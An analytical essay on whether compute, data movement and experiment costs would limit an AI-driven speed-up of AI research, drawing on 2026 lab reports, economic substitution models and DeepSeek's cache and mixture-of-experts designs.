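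Outside estimates were higher. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread about the disclosure, Nesov recalls guessing that the first training run for the Claude Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic. Nesov now thinks it took about half as much hardware time. The disclosure covers most models but not all, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov has lowered his guess for Anthropic's next large model from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27. A run of that size would still be about 13 times below the point where utilization falls. At the earlier growth rate, developers would reach that point in a little under two more years.

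During a software intelligence explosion, however, the stock of chips stays fixed, and even a large stock can't do much more than 10^28 FLOP in three months. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At the 2024 price of $3.50 an hour, that would rent about 1.3 million H100s for the quarter. A single training run that used all of them at 40% utilization could do about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, but they would have to do five times as much per dollar as an H100 to reach the limit.

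Progress may not require larger training runs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

### Why faster progress would need shorter runs

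Data movement is more likely to matter if a developer wants to train new models faster. Both limits grow with the square of the time available, so a run that has to finish in a tenth of the time can be only a hundredth as large. The table applies this rule to H100s and dense models. The last column shows how many chips, running at full speed, are needed to do the work in the second column.

| Length of run | Utilization falls at | Latency wall | H100s that can work efficiently |
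|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 2 × 10^31 FLOP | 2.6 million |
| 9 days | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 260,000 |
| 1 day | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 29,000 |

A run of 10^26 FLOP could therefore be shortened to about six days without lowering utilization. If new models now take about three months to train, developers could train them roughly 14 times as fast, provided they had about 180,000 H100s available. They could shorten the run further by accepting lower utilization, to a minimum of about five and a half hours.

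Better software can lower this minimum. If researchers can reach the same capability with a hundredth of the arithmetic, the shortest efficient run becomes ten times shorter. Data movement limits how quickly one generation of models can follow another, but the limit loosens as training becomes more efficient. Runs would stay long if developers instead used the efficiency gains to train more capable models.

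### Reinforcement learning has to wait for long attempts

After training a model on text (pretraining), developers usually improve it through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, software grades them, and the chips adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This stage can raise capabilities a lot without changing pretraining. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

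The model generates its attempts through decode, so more chips can produce more attempts at once but can't make a long one finish much sooner. Davies and colleagues' estimates for Llama 3 405B imply that an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 40 minutes when user caches fill the memory and a little over two minutes when a single copy runs alone on 128 dies. If every update had to wait for such an attempt, 1,000 updates would take about four weeks in the slower setting and a day and a half in the faster one, compared with a latency minimum of about four seconds for 1,000 pretraining updates.

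*RollPacker* (2025) found that generating attempts took around 70% of training time and that the longest responses were 25 to 32 times as long as the typical one. *DORA* (2026) gives a similar share of 50% to 80%, and *Laminar* (2025) gives up to 83.1% for reasoning tasks, although both cite earlier work for these figures. Near the end of each round, most of the chips sit idle while a few long attempts finish. *Seer* (2025) found that this last phase can take nearly half of the generation time. *Part II* (2025), a paper on the training system ROLL Flash, reports that extra GPUs shorten the weight updates but only marginally reduce the wait for long responses.

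One remedy is to spread the remaining attempts over more chips. *RollPacker* adjusts how many chips share each copy of the model during training, which shortened generation by up to 21.9%. Speculative decoding can also speed up the remaining attempts without changing how the model learns.

Asynchronous training goes further by letting the chips start new attempts and update the weights while long attempts are still running. If generation takes 70% of the training time and half of that is spent waiting for long attempts, removing the wait would save 35% of the time and make training about 1.5 times as fast. DeepSeek now uses asynchronous generation for nearly all its reinforcement learning, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that efficiency "improved substantially".

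The drawback of asynchronous training is that the model learns from attempts that its older versions produced. *Seer* reports that many developers still prefer synchronous training because models learn more reliably with it, and *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes most large-scale systems as still synchronous. At first, DeepSeek's engineers saw their training metrics swing sharply when they added new work a whole batch at a time, and long attempts still caused stalls when they added it one problem at a time.

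*Laminar* reports that allowing attempts to be one update old is not enough to hide the delay from the longest ones. If an attempt takes 40 minutes and the chips update the weights every two minutes, the model that produced it is 20 updates out of date by the time it finishes. Research tasks that take hours or days would make this worse, because developers would have to train on much older attempts or update the weights less often.

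## Whether experiments hold back automated research

Developers use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final runs and 90% went to experiments, such as trial runs of new architectures and training methods. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

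Automated researchers would run on the same chips as their experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If the number of chips is fixed, the more compute AI researchers use to think, the less is left for experiments. A large AI workforce can therefore speed up research a lot only if extra thinking can make up for having fewer experiments.

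### How a shortage of compute caps progress

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one.

A common formula for the speed of progress is

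speed = (½ × *K*^ρ + ½ × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here *K* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is research labour. Both are relative to today's level, so today's speed is 1.

If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 2 / (1/*K* + 1/*L*). With *K* fixed at 1, ten times as much labour gives 2/1.1, or 1.82 times today's speed. A thousand times as much gives 2/1.001, or just under 2 times. Extra labour shrinks 1/*L* towards zero but leaves 1/*K* unchanged, so the speed never reaches twice today's.

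| σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

With ten times the labour, the speeds differ by less than a factor of two, so early gains from automation would be weak evidence of where the ceiling is.

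### The objection and an attempt to test it

Tom Davidson sets out the compute-bottleneck objection in a Forethought note. Machine learning is empirical, so researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Better researchers can get more out of the same compute, but only up to a point. Progress would then slow, because ideas get harder to find and each advance takes more experiments than the last.

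Scientists in other fields report a similar problem. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science*. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

How much this matters for AI depends on σ, and sceptics have taken its value from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about six times today's speed. Davidson reports that estimates from across the economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times.

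Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 yearly observations of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each company, they examined how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the rental price of compute. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, the formula above puts no ceiling on the speed of progress, and a thousand times as much labour would make progress about 330 times as fast.

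The second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at about the size of its largest training runs. If those runs grow tenfold, the same research compute is enough for only a tenth as many experiments. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

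The two versions disagree because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier-scale experiments became more expensive relative to wages. As compute became cheaper, companies devoted a growing share of their spending to it, as they would if they were using it in place of labour. The share they spent on frontier-scale experiments also grew, although it should have fallen if companies could easily do without them.

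The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This implies that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make their second estimate badly wrong. Their first estimate is also sensitive to how they calculated compute prices. A different method lowered it to 0.89, which implies a ceiling of around 300. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

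### Davidson's replies

Davidson argues that research depends on the number of experiments, which can grow even when compute doesn't. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments near the frontier matter, and that these don't come to need less compute because the frontier keeps moving. But Davidson says that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments over time, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence that such experiments are not a strict bottleneck, although leading companies also gained a larger share of the world's chips, so the number of experiments they could run may have fallen less.

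Davidson also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median guess was six times, which already exceeds the ceiling of 5.7 times that the manufacturing estimate implies. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but anyone who accepts the ceiling must believe that the median guess is too high.

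Finally, AI researchers could choose the routes to progress that need the least compute. They could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, collect better data, or improve the software that surrounds a model. Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. A value of 0.83 gives the thirtyfold cap described earlier. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

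Much of this rests on judgement. Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, but acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

### Whether labour and compute are in balance today

The ceilings in the table assume that 1% more labour speeds up research today as much as 1% more compute does. Critics object that this balance would be a remarkable coincidence. If we calibrated the formula in the same way to a company with today's chips but only one slow researcher, using a σ of 0.71, it would predict that billions of superintelligent researchers could make the company's research only 5.7 times as fast. Real companies already exceed a lone researcher's speed by much more than that.

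The ceiling depends heavily on the weight given to compute. With the same σ, it rises to 15.6 if that weight is one-third instead of one-half, and falls to 2.8 if it is two-thirds.

Some evidence suggests that neither researchers nor compute is overabundant. Companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more compute. Spending gives a rough idea of each input's weight, because Cunningham and colleagues show that the weight equals the input's share of spending if a company minimizes its costs. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. Compute would then have a weight of about two-thirds, so correcting the calibration could strengthen the objection instead of weakening it.

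### Waiting for results

These models count compute in FLOP, but memory and the links between chips can also limit an experiment. When researchers train a small model to test a new architecture, arithmetic usually limits the speed, as in other training. Testing a finished model on long problems is mostly decode, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. Reinforcement learning experiments also depend on decode, and are held up until the longest attempts finish. Links between servers matter mainly when an experiment is too large for one server, or when researchers spread it over many servers to get the result sooner.

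Slow memory makes experiments occupy chips for longer, so a developer can run fewer of them. It would limit experiments more if researchers spent more of their compute on long agent tasks and less on training small models, because reducing arithmetic would then speed up fewer experiments.

Running each experiment on more chips can shorten the wait for its result without changing the total computation a set of experiments needs. Suppose a developer plans 1,000 experiments, each of which takes a day on 1% of its chips. If it runs 100 at a time, the set takes ten days, and researchers can learn from earlier results only once a day. If all the chips could work on one experiment at a time without losing efficiency, each would take about 14 minutes. The set would still take ten days, but every experiment could build on all the previous ones. Fast AI researchers would benefit most from this schedule,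 since they could plan the next experiment within minutes.

Data movement makes such a schedule wasteful for large experiments. An experiment of 10^24 FLOP uses 1% as much compute as a 10^26 FLOP training run. Under the limits on training runs described earlier, a developer with enough H100s could finish it in about 15 hours without losing much efficiency. More chips would shorten the wait at a higher cost, but latency alone would still take about half an hour.

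Forethought's report on automated AI research argues that experiments and training runs could keep getting shorter, since better algorithms have historically made both more efficient. Many such gains also reduce data movement. If a model reaches the same loss with half as many tokens, for example, it needs half as many updates of the same size. But some gains shorten runs without reducing the number of operations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, which calculates attention with less memory traffic. Measures of algorithmic progress that count only FLOP miss this improvement.

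### Whether small experiments are enough

Experiments that fit on a single server avoid the slow links between servers. At 40% utilization, eight H100s can do about 3 × 10^20 FLOP in a day, enough to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight. A developer could run 160,000 such experiments a day if it rented 1.3 million H100s, the number it could rent with Anthropic's estimated spending.

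Each of these experiments is more than 300,000 times smaller than a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so they are useful only if their results carry over to large models. Gundlach and colleagues found reasons to doubt that they do. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed newer features from small transformers and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same loss. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. At the smallest scale, all the innovations they tested together reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 7.9.

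The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to typical training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, and that all the innovations together cut it by a factor of 3,360. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, whose benefits both depend on scale, account for 88% of the total reduction when measured logarithmically. These estimates extrapolate a long way, since the largest transformer tested had only 29 million weights.

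If future advances follow this pattern, researchers who rely on small experiments may overlook the best ideas. Some methods might even do worse than existing ones until the models are large. Small experiments have already misled researchers about how to balance model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended training large models on too little data, partly because they had derived their rule from small ones. Hoffmann and colleagues published a better rule in 2022.

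However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with model size by comparing trends across networks of several sizes, all with fewer than 30 million weights. A series of small experiments can therefore reveal a gain that a single one would not, although the trend may not continue at larger scales.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers found algorithms suited to large runs because they kept adding compute and had little reason to look for other kinds. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might instead look for methods that make better use of small runs. Their task would also be easier in one respect, because the largest training run would stop growing and new methods would only have to work at a scale developers can already test. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that capabilities will eventually stagnate on fixed chips if the best algorithms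 improve results only with more compute.

Cheap experiments don't guarantee progress either. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors could still speed up training by a further 1% for about $2,500 of labour. The agents' results come from a single run, but they suggest that the agents ran short of good ideas before compute.

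### What AI laboratories reported in 2026

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

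Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because AI could contribute a lot to each new model while progress stays at its earlier rate if further improvements are also getting harder to find. The October report is better evidence about speed because it compares measurements over time.

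Anthropic's progress appears to have accelerated. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the company's research for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. Since October 2025, the company's capability index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI's contribution alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. When METR included models from all developers, the total speed-up was only 1.4 times.

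Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

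A 1.7-fold speed-up is compatible with every row of the table above. That speed-up would require about six times as much effective labour if σ is 0.5 and about three times as much if σ is 1. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high. METR (2026) also gave little weight to an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge such effects.

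Counts of code are no easier to interpret. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Research need not have sped up as much, for a reason given in a LessWrong discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every unit of progress needs fixed amounts of code and other work, then even instant coding would at most double their useful output. An eightfold rise in code would mean either that code can replace some of the other work or that much of the extra code adds little.

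All these companies were also buying more chips, so none of the reports shows what AI labour can do when compute for experiments stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a company test this directly by giving its research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

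## Changes to models that cut the data moved per token

A model's design, as well as the hardware, affects how many bytes the chips move for each token and how often they wait for one another. Researchers can therefore reduce both without new chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, publishes enough detail about its designs for others to count the bytes moved per token.

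### Storing less for each earlier token

Attention is the step in each layer that lets a new token draw on earlier ones. The layer computes a query for the new token, compares it with a key stored for each earlier token, and blends the earlier tokens' values according to how well their keys match. Queries, keys and values are all lists of numbers. Each layer repeats this in many parallel "heads", which pick up different relationships between tokens. Only the keys and values go into the cache, so

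bytes per token = 2 × layers × sets of keys and values per layer × numbers per key × bytes per number

In the original transformer design, every attention head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention reduces the data per token by having several heads share one set. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, each with 128 heads that use 128 numbers per key and per value. If every head had its own set, the keys and values would take 2 × 126 × 128 × 128, or about 4.1 million, bytes per token at 8 bits per number. Meta instead used 8 sets per layer, so each token takes about 258,000 bytes, a sixteenth as much. Arif and colleagues put the usual saving at three- to eightfold. Heads that share keys can differ less in the information they pick up, so designers can't keep merging sets without losing quality.

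DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, in which each layer stores one compressed list per token, and every head can recover its own keys and values from it. The list has 512 numbers, plus 64 that encode the token's position. With 61 layers and 8-bit numbers, each token takes 61 × 576 bytes, or about 35,000, roughly a seventh of Llama's figure.

In DeepSeek-V3's latent attention, all 128 heads calculate with the same stored numbers, so the dies perform 16 times as many operations per byte of cache as they do for Llama. Latent attention saves bandwidth by using arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle.

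### Reading less of the context

Sparse attention avoids reading the whole cache for every new token. A small index holds a short key for each cache entry. The chips score all these keys, then fetch only the best-matching entries in full.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that also merge entries. Some layers merge the entries of a few neighbouring tokens into one and fetch only the best matches. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and read all the merged entries. All the layers also use uncompressed entries for a window of recent tokens. At a context of a million tokens, the cache is 10% of the predecessor's size in the larger model, V4-Pro, and 7% in the smaller, V4-Flash.

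A later model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, needs only about a quarter of V4-Flash's cache because most of its layers no longer store one of their own. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 38 of its 40 layers use the long-range cache, but only four write to it, and the others reuse what those four stored. An entry takes 288 bytes and its index key 68. Three of the four layers store one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth stores one for every token, so

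bytes per token = (3 × ½ + 1) × (288 + 68) = 890

The table compares the designs. The figures for a million tokens are extrapolations for Llama and DeepSeek-V3, which don't accept contexts that long.

| Design | Cache per token | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, if no heads shared keys | 4,100 KB | 528 GB | 4,100 GB |
| Llama 3 405B (grouped-query) | 258 KB | 33 GB | 258 GB |
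| DeepSeek-V3 (latent) | 35 KB | 4.5 GB | 35 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (sparse and shared) | 0.89 KB | 0.11 GB | 0.89 GB |

The last step is a 39-fold reduction. Storing the equivalent of 2.5 layers instead of 61 contributes a factor of about 24, and smaller entries contribute a factor of only about 1.6.

The chips don't read all of the 0.89 gigabytes for each token. They scan the index, which takes up 170 megabytes at a million tokens, and then fetch 512 full entries per layer, less than 6 megabytes in total. One Blackwell-class die could read both in about 0.05 milliseconds, compared with 65 milliseconds for Llama's million-token cache. The index scan still grows with the context, so sparse attention delays the slowdown from very long contexts but doesn't eliminate it.

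DeepSeek reports only marginal losses in quality from the compressed cache, but it changed its training data at the same time, so the cache's effect is hard to isolate. DeepSeek also notes that performance suffers if the whole network relies on a single selection of entries, so the second half of V4.1-Flash makes a new selection every four layers.

Linear attention replaces the cache with a fixed-size summary that the model updates after each token, so the bytes read per token stop growing with the context. But the summary can't hold every detail of a long document, so models that rely on linear attention alone are worse at recalling exact passages.

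These savings let the same hardware run many more copies. At a context of 128,000 tokens, the 128 dies described earlier hold about 2,700 copies of DeepSeek-V3. If V4.1-Flash's weights take one byte each, the same dies have room for about 100,000 copies. In each pass, reading about 3.6 terabytes from memory would take 7 milliseconds, and the arithmetic would take at least 11 milliseconds. Arithmetic would therefore limit each copy to at most 90 tokens per second.

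Real systems would be slower. Epoch AI found that they reach 30% of peak bandwidth in practice. At that rate, reading would take about 23 milliseconds and memory would again be the limit, but the dies would still produce about 4 million tokens per second, nearly 40 times DeepSeek-V3's theoretical maximum.

A single fast copy gains much less from the smaller cache. With one user, the 128 dies could read V4.1-Flash's active weights in 0.03 milliseconds but would spend 0.18 milliseconds synchronizing, so the copy would generate about 4,700 tokens per second. That is almost twice DeepSeek-V3's 2,500, and the largest part of the gain comes from synchronizing less often, because V4.1-Flash has 40 layers instead of 61.

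### Reading fewer and narrower weights

A mixture-of-experts design reduces the number of weights used for each token. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights in its main network but uses 16 billion for each token it writes. In each layer, one expert processes every token, and the model picks 6 of the other 384 experts for each token. For a single copy, this cuts the weights read per token about 35-fold.

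As with DeepSeek-V3, large batches use almost all the experts, so most of the saving in bytes disappears, while the saving in arithmetic remains. Each of the 384 experts processes only one token in 64. Counting only the time spent reading weights, a batch would therefore need about 18,000 tokens, instead of 280, to keep the arithmetic units busy.

Mixture-of-experts models also need more memory, because every expert has to be available, and more communication, as Ma and Patterson point out. Sending a token to an expert and back moves 3*h* bytes, and the expert's work takes 6*hd* operations, where *h* is the model's width and *d* is the expert's. The ratio is 2*d*, or 6,144 operations per byte for V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* concludes that chips can fully overlap this communication with computation if they have at least one byte per second of link bandwidth for every 6,144 operations per second.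 For the Blackwell-class die, that is about 370 gigabytes per second.

This calculation is about bandwidth and assumes the chips have plenty of arithmetic to do. In tests on eight GPUs, Arif and colleagues found that the latency of routing and synchronization limited the speed of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3.

Storing weights at lower precision reduces the data moved per token. DeepSeek-V4 stores most of its experts' weights at 4 bits instead of the usual 8, and DeepSeek rounds them during training so that the model can adapt. The multiplications run no faster on current chips, because the other number in each multiplication still has 8 bits.

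V4.1-Flash also uses 4-bit numbers in its cache. Each group of 16 shares an 8-bit scaling factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average. DeepSeek kept 8 bits for the window of recent tokens, where rounding did more damage.

Developers can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. This reduces the weights more than the cache. According to figures from Arif and colleagues, a distilled model with 32 billion weights needs 262 kilobytes of cache per token at 16 bits, and one with 70 billion needs 328. The smaller model has less than half the weights but only a fifth less cache, so the benefit is smallest when many copies have long contexts.

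Smaller models also fail sooner as problems get harder. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested a family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on four classes of arithmetic and algorithmic problems. For each model, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the problem got larger. Larger models could handle larger problems, with diminishing returns, but did not use their resources more efficiently. A small model may therefore handle routine work efficiently but be useless for the hardest steps of a research project.

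### Producing several tokens per pass

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, so each read of the large model's weights and cache, and each round of waiting, covers several tokens. With the usual checking rule, this doesn't reduce quality, because the large model rejects drafted tokens as needed to keep its output distribution the same.

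If the large model accepts each guess with probability *p* and checks *k* guesses per pass, then

average tokens per pass = (1 − *p*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *p*)

With five guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, a pass yields 3.7 tokens on average. Even unlimited guesses would yield only 5, because the first wrong guess invalidates all those after it. Making more guesses per pass is worthwhile only if the helper becomes more accurate.

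Mixture-of-experts models gain less, because each guessed token can use different experts. If one copy of DeepSeek-V3 runs on the 128 dies, each pass takes 0.12 milliseconds for reading and 0.27 for synchronization. Checking six tokens at once could require up to 5.6 times as much reading if the choice of experts is random. The pass would then take 0.94 milliseconds and yield 3.7 tokens, making the copy about 1.5 times as fast rather than 3.7 times. The gain comes entirely from spending less time per token on synchronization, since the bytes read per token rise. Neighbouring tokens probably share some experts, which would increase the speedup.

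Speculation and batching also draw on the same spare arithmetic capacity, so rejected guesses waste work when the chips are already busy with many users. The helper in V4.1-Flash guesses five tokens at a time and estimates how likely each is to be accepted. The serving software then adjusts how many guesses it checks based on how busy the system is.

Diffusion language models draft a whole block of tokens at once, rather than in order, and then revise all of it over several rounds. A model that writes 256 tokens in 32 rounds reads its weights 32 times instead of 256, but it processes every token 32 times. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile for a single copy, whose arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but not for a large batch.

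Ma and Patterson list diffusion as the one recent trend that increases only the demand for arithmetic, which they consider relatively easy to supply. They don't assess how well diffusion models reason. A diffusion model can't fully condition each token on the others it chooses in the same round, so a long argument in which each step depends on the last probably needs many rounds, and each additional round reduces the saving in data movement.

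### Whether savings in training arithmetic are also savings in bytes

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on estimates of algorithmic efficiency, or how much less computation a new model needs to match an old one. Most of these estimates count only the arithmetic used in training. If that arithmetic fell while the data moved to run a model stayed the same, the forecasts would overstate how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run.

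The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. As Tadepalli reports, the study found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction per year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the record to newer models by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. They used three generations of Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with training compute when the training method stays the same, then calculated how much less compute later models needed for the same capability. Their central estimate is a sixfold reduction per year. The range is wide, from 1 to 50, mainly because the three Llama generations give very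 different results. They also left out distilled models, which are among the cheapest to run.

The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with less training compute than any before them, and found that the compute required fell 16- to 60-fold per year. A commenter on LessWrong, where the paper appeared, objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The developers of both models are widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes later models look more efficient by comparison.

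None of these estimates measures bytes moved, and a change that saves arithmetic can increase data movement. The switch from LSTMs to transformers was the largest saving in training arithmetic that Gundlach and colleagues identified. But an LSTM carries a summary of fixed size from one token to the next, while a transformer needs a cache that grows with its context. Latent and sparse attention now reduce the memory problem this created. DeepSeek-V4's 4-bit weights save bytes but would not change a count of operations.

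An improvement that reduces both arithmetic and bytes moved may reduce bytes by less. If a better method cuts training arithmetic to a third and developers split the saving evenly between weights and training tokens, the model becomes only 1.7 times smaller. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) points to a less even split in the 2024 estimates, in which gains equivalent to a larger model grew about a tenth as fast as gains equivalent to more data. With that split, cutting training arithmetic to a third each year would shrink the weights by only about 10% a year.

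However, developers can use savings on data to train a smaller model for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold cut in the compute needed to run a model takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. At that rate, a threefold saving in training, used entirely to make the model smaller, would cut the compute needed to run it by a factor of 1.7 to 3. On a fixed stock of chips, this extra training leaves less compute for experiments and for running AI researchers.

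### What prices and open models show

Prices are better evidence, because a company pays for a chip's time whether the chip is calculating or waiting for memory. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked the cost of reaching given benchmark scores from April 2024 to November 2025. They counted all the tokens each model used, so a model that was cheap per token but needed long reasoning didn't look cheaper than it was. The cost fell 5- to 10-fold per year. To separate better software from falling profit margins and better chips, they looked only at open models, which any company can offer, and removed the effect of hardware improvements. The remaining decline in cost was about threefold per year.

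The threefold estimate comes only from models that offered the best price for their score at the time. But across all open models, the adjusted cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, did not fall. For SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs, the data were too few to rule out zero progress.

The correction for hardware may also be too small. It assumes that chips' arithmetic speed per dollar grows by about 30% each year. The number of agents that chips can run has recently grown faster than their arithmetic speed, so some of the threefold gain could be due to hardware.

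*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a cache that takes 437 times fewer bytes per token than that of DeepSeek's first model, released in late 2023. The cache has therefore shrunk about 8.5-fold per year, faster than most estimates of the decline in training arithmetic.

Between DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash, the bytes in weights and cache fell faster than training arithmetic. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion active weights, and V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens with 16 billion. At the usual six operations per active weight per token, training arithmetic fell by a factor of about 2.2, while the total number of weights fell by a factor of 2.9 and the cache by a factor of about 6. Before the final stages of training, V4.1-Flash was about as good as V4-Pro at knowledge, reasoning and coding, and 5% to 10% better on tests that DeepSeek had held back. This is only one pair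 of models, which DeepSeek chose itself, and the company attributes part of the gain to better data.

| Source | What fell, for a given capability | Reduction per year |
|---|---|---|
| Study led by Ho, 2024 | Training arithmetic | 2.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training arithmetic | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Training arithmetic | 16- to 60-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price study | Cost of running a model | 5- to 10-fold |
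| The same, adjusted for hardware and competition | Cost of running a model | About 3-fold |

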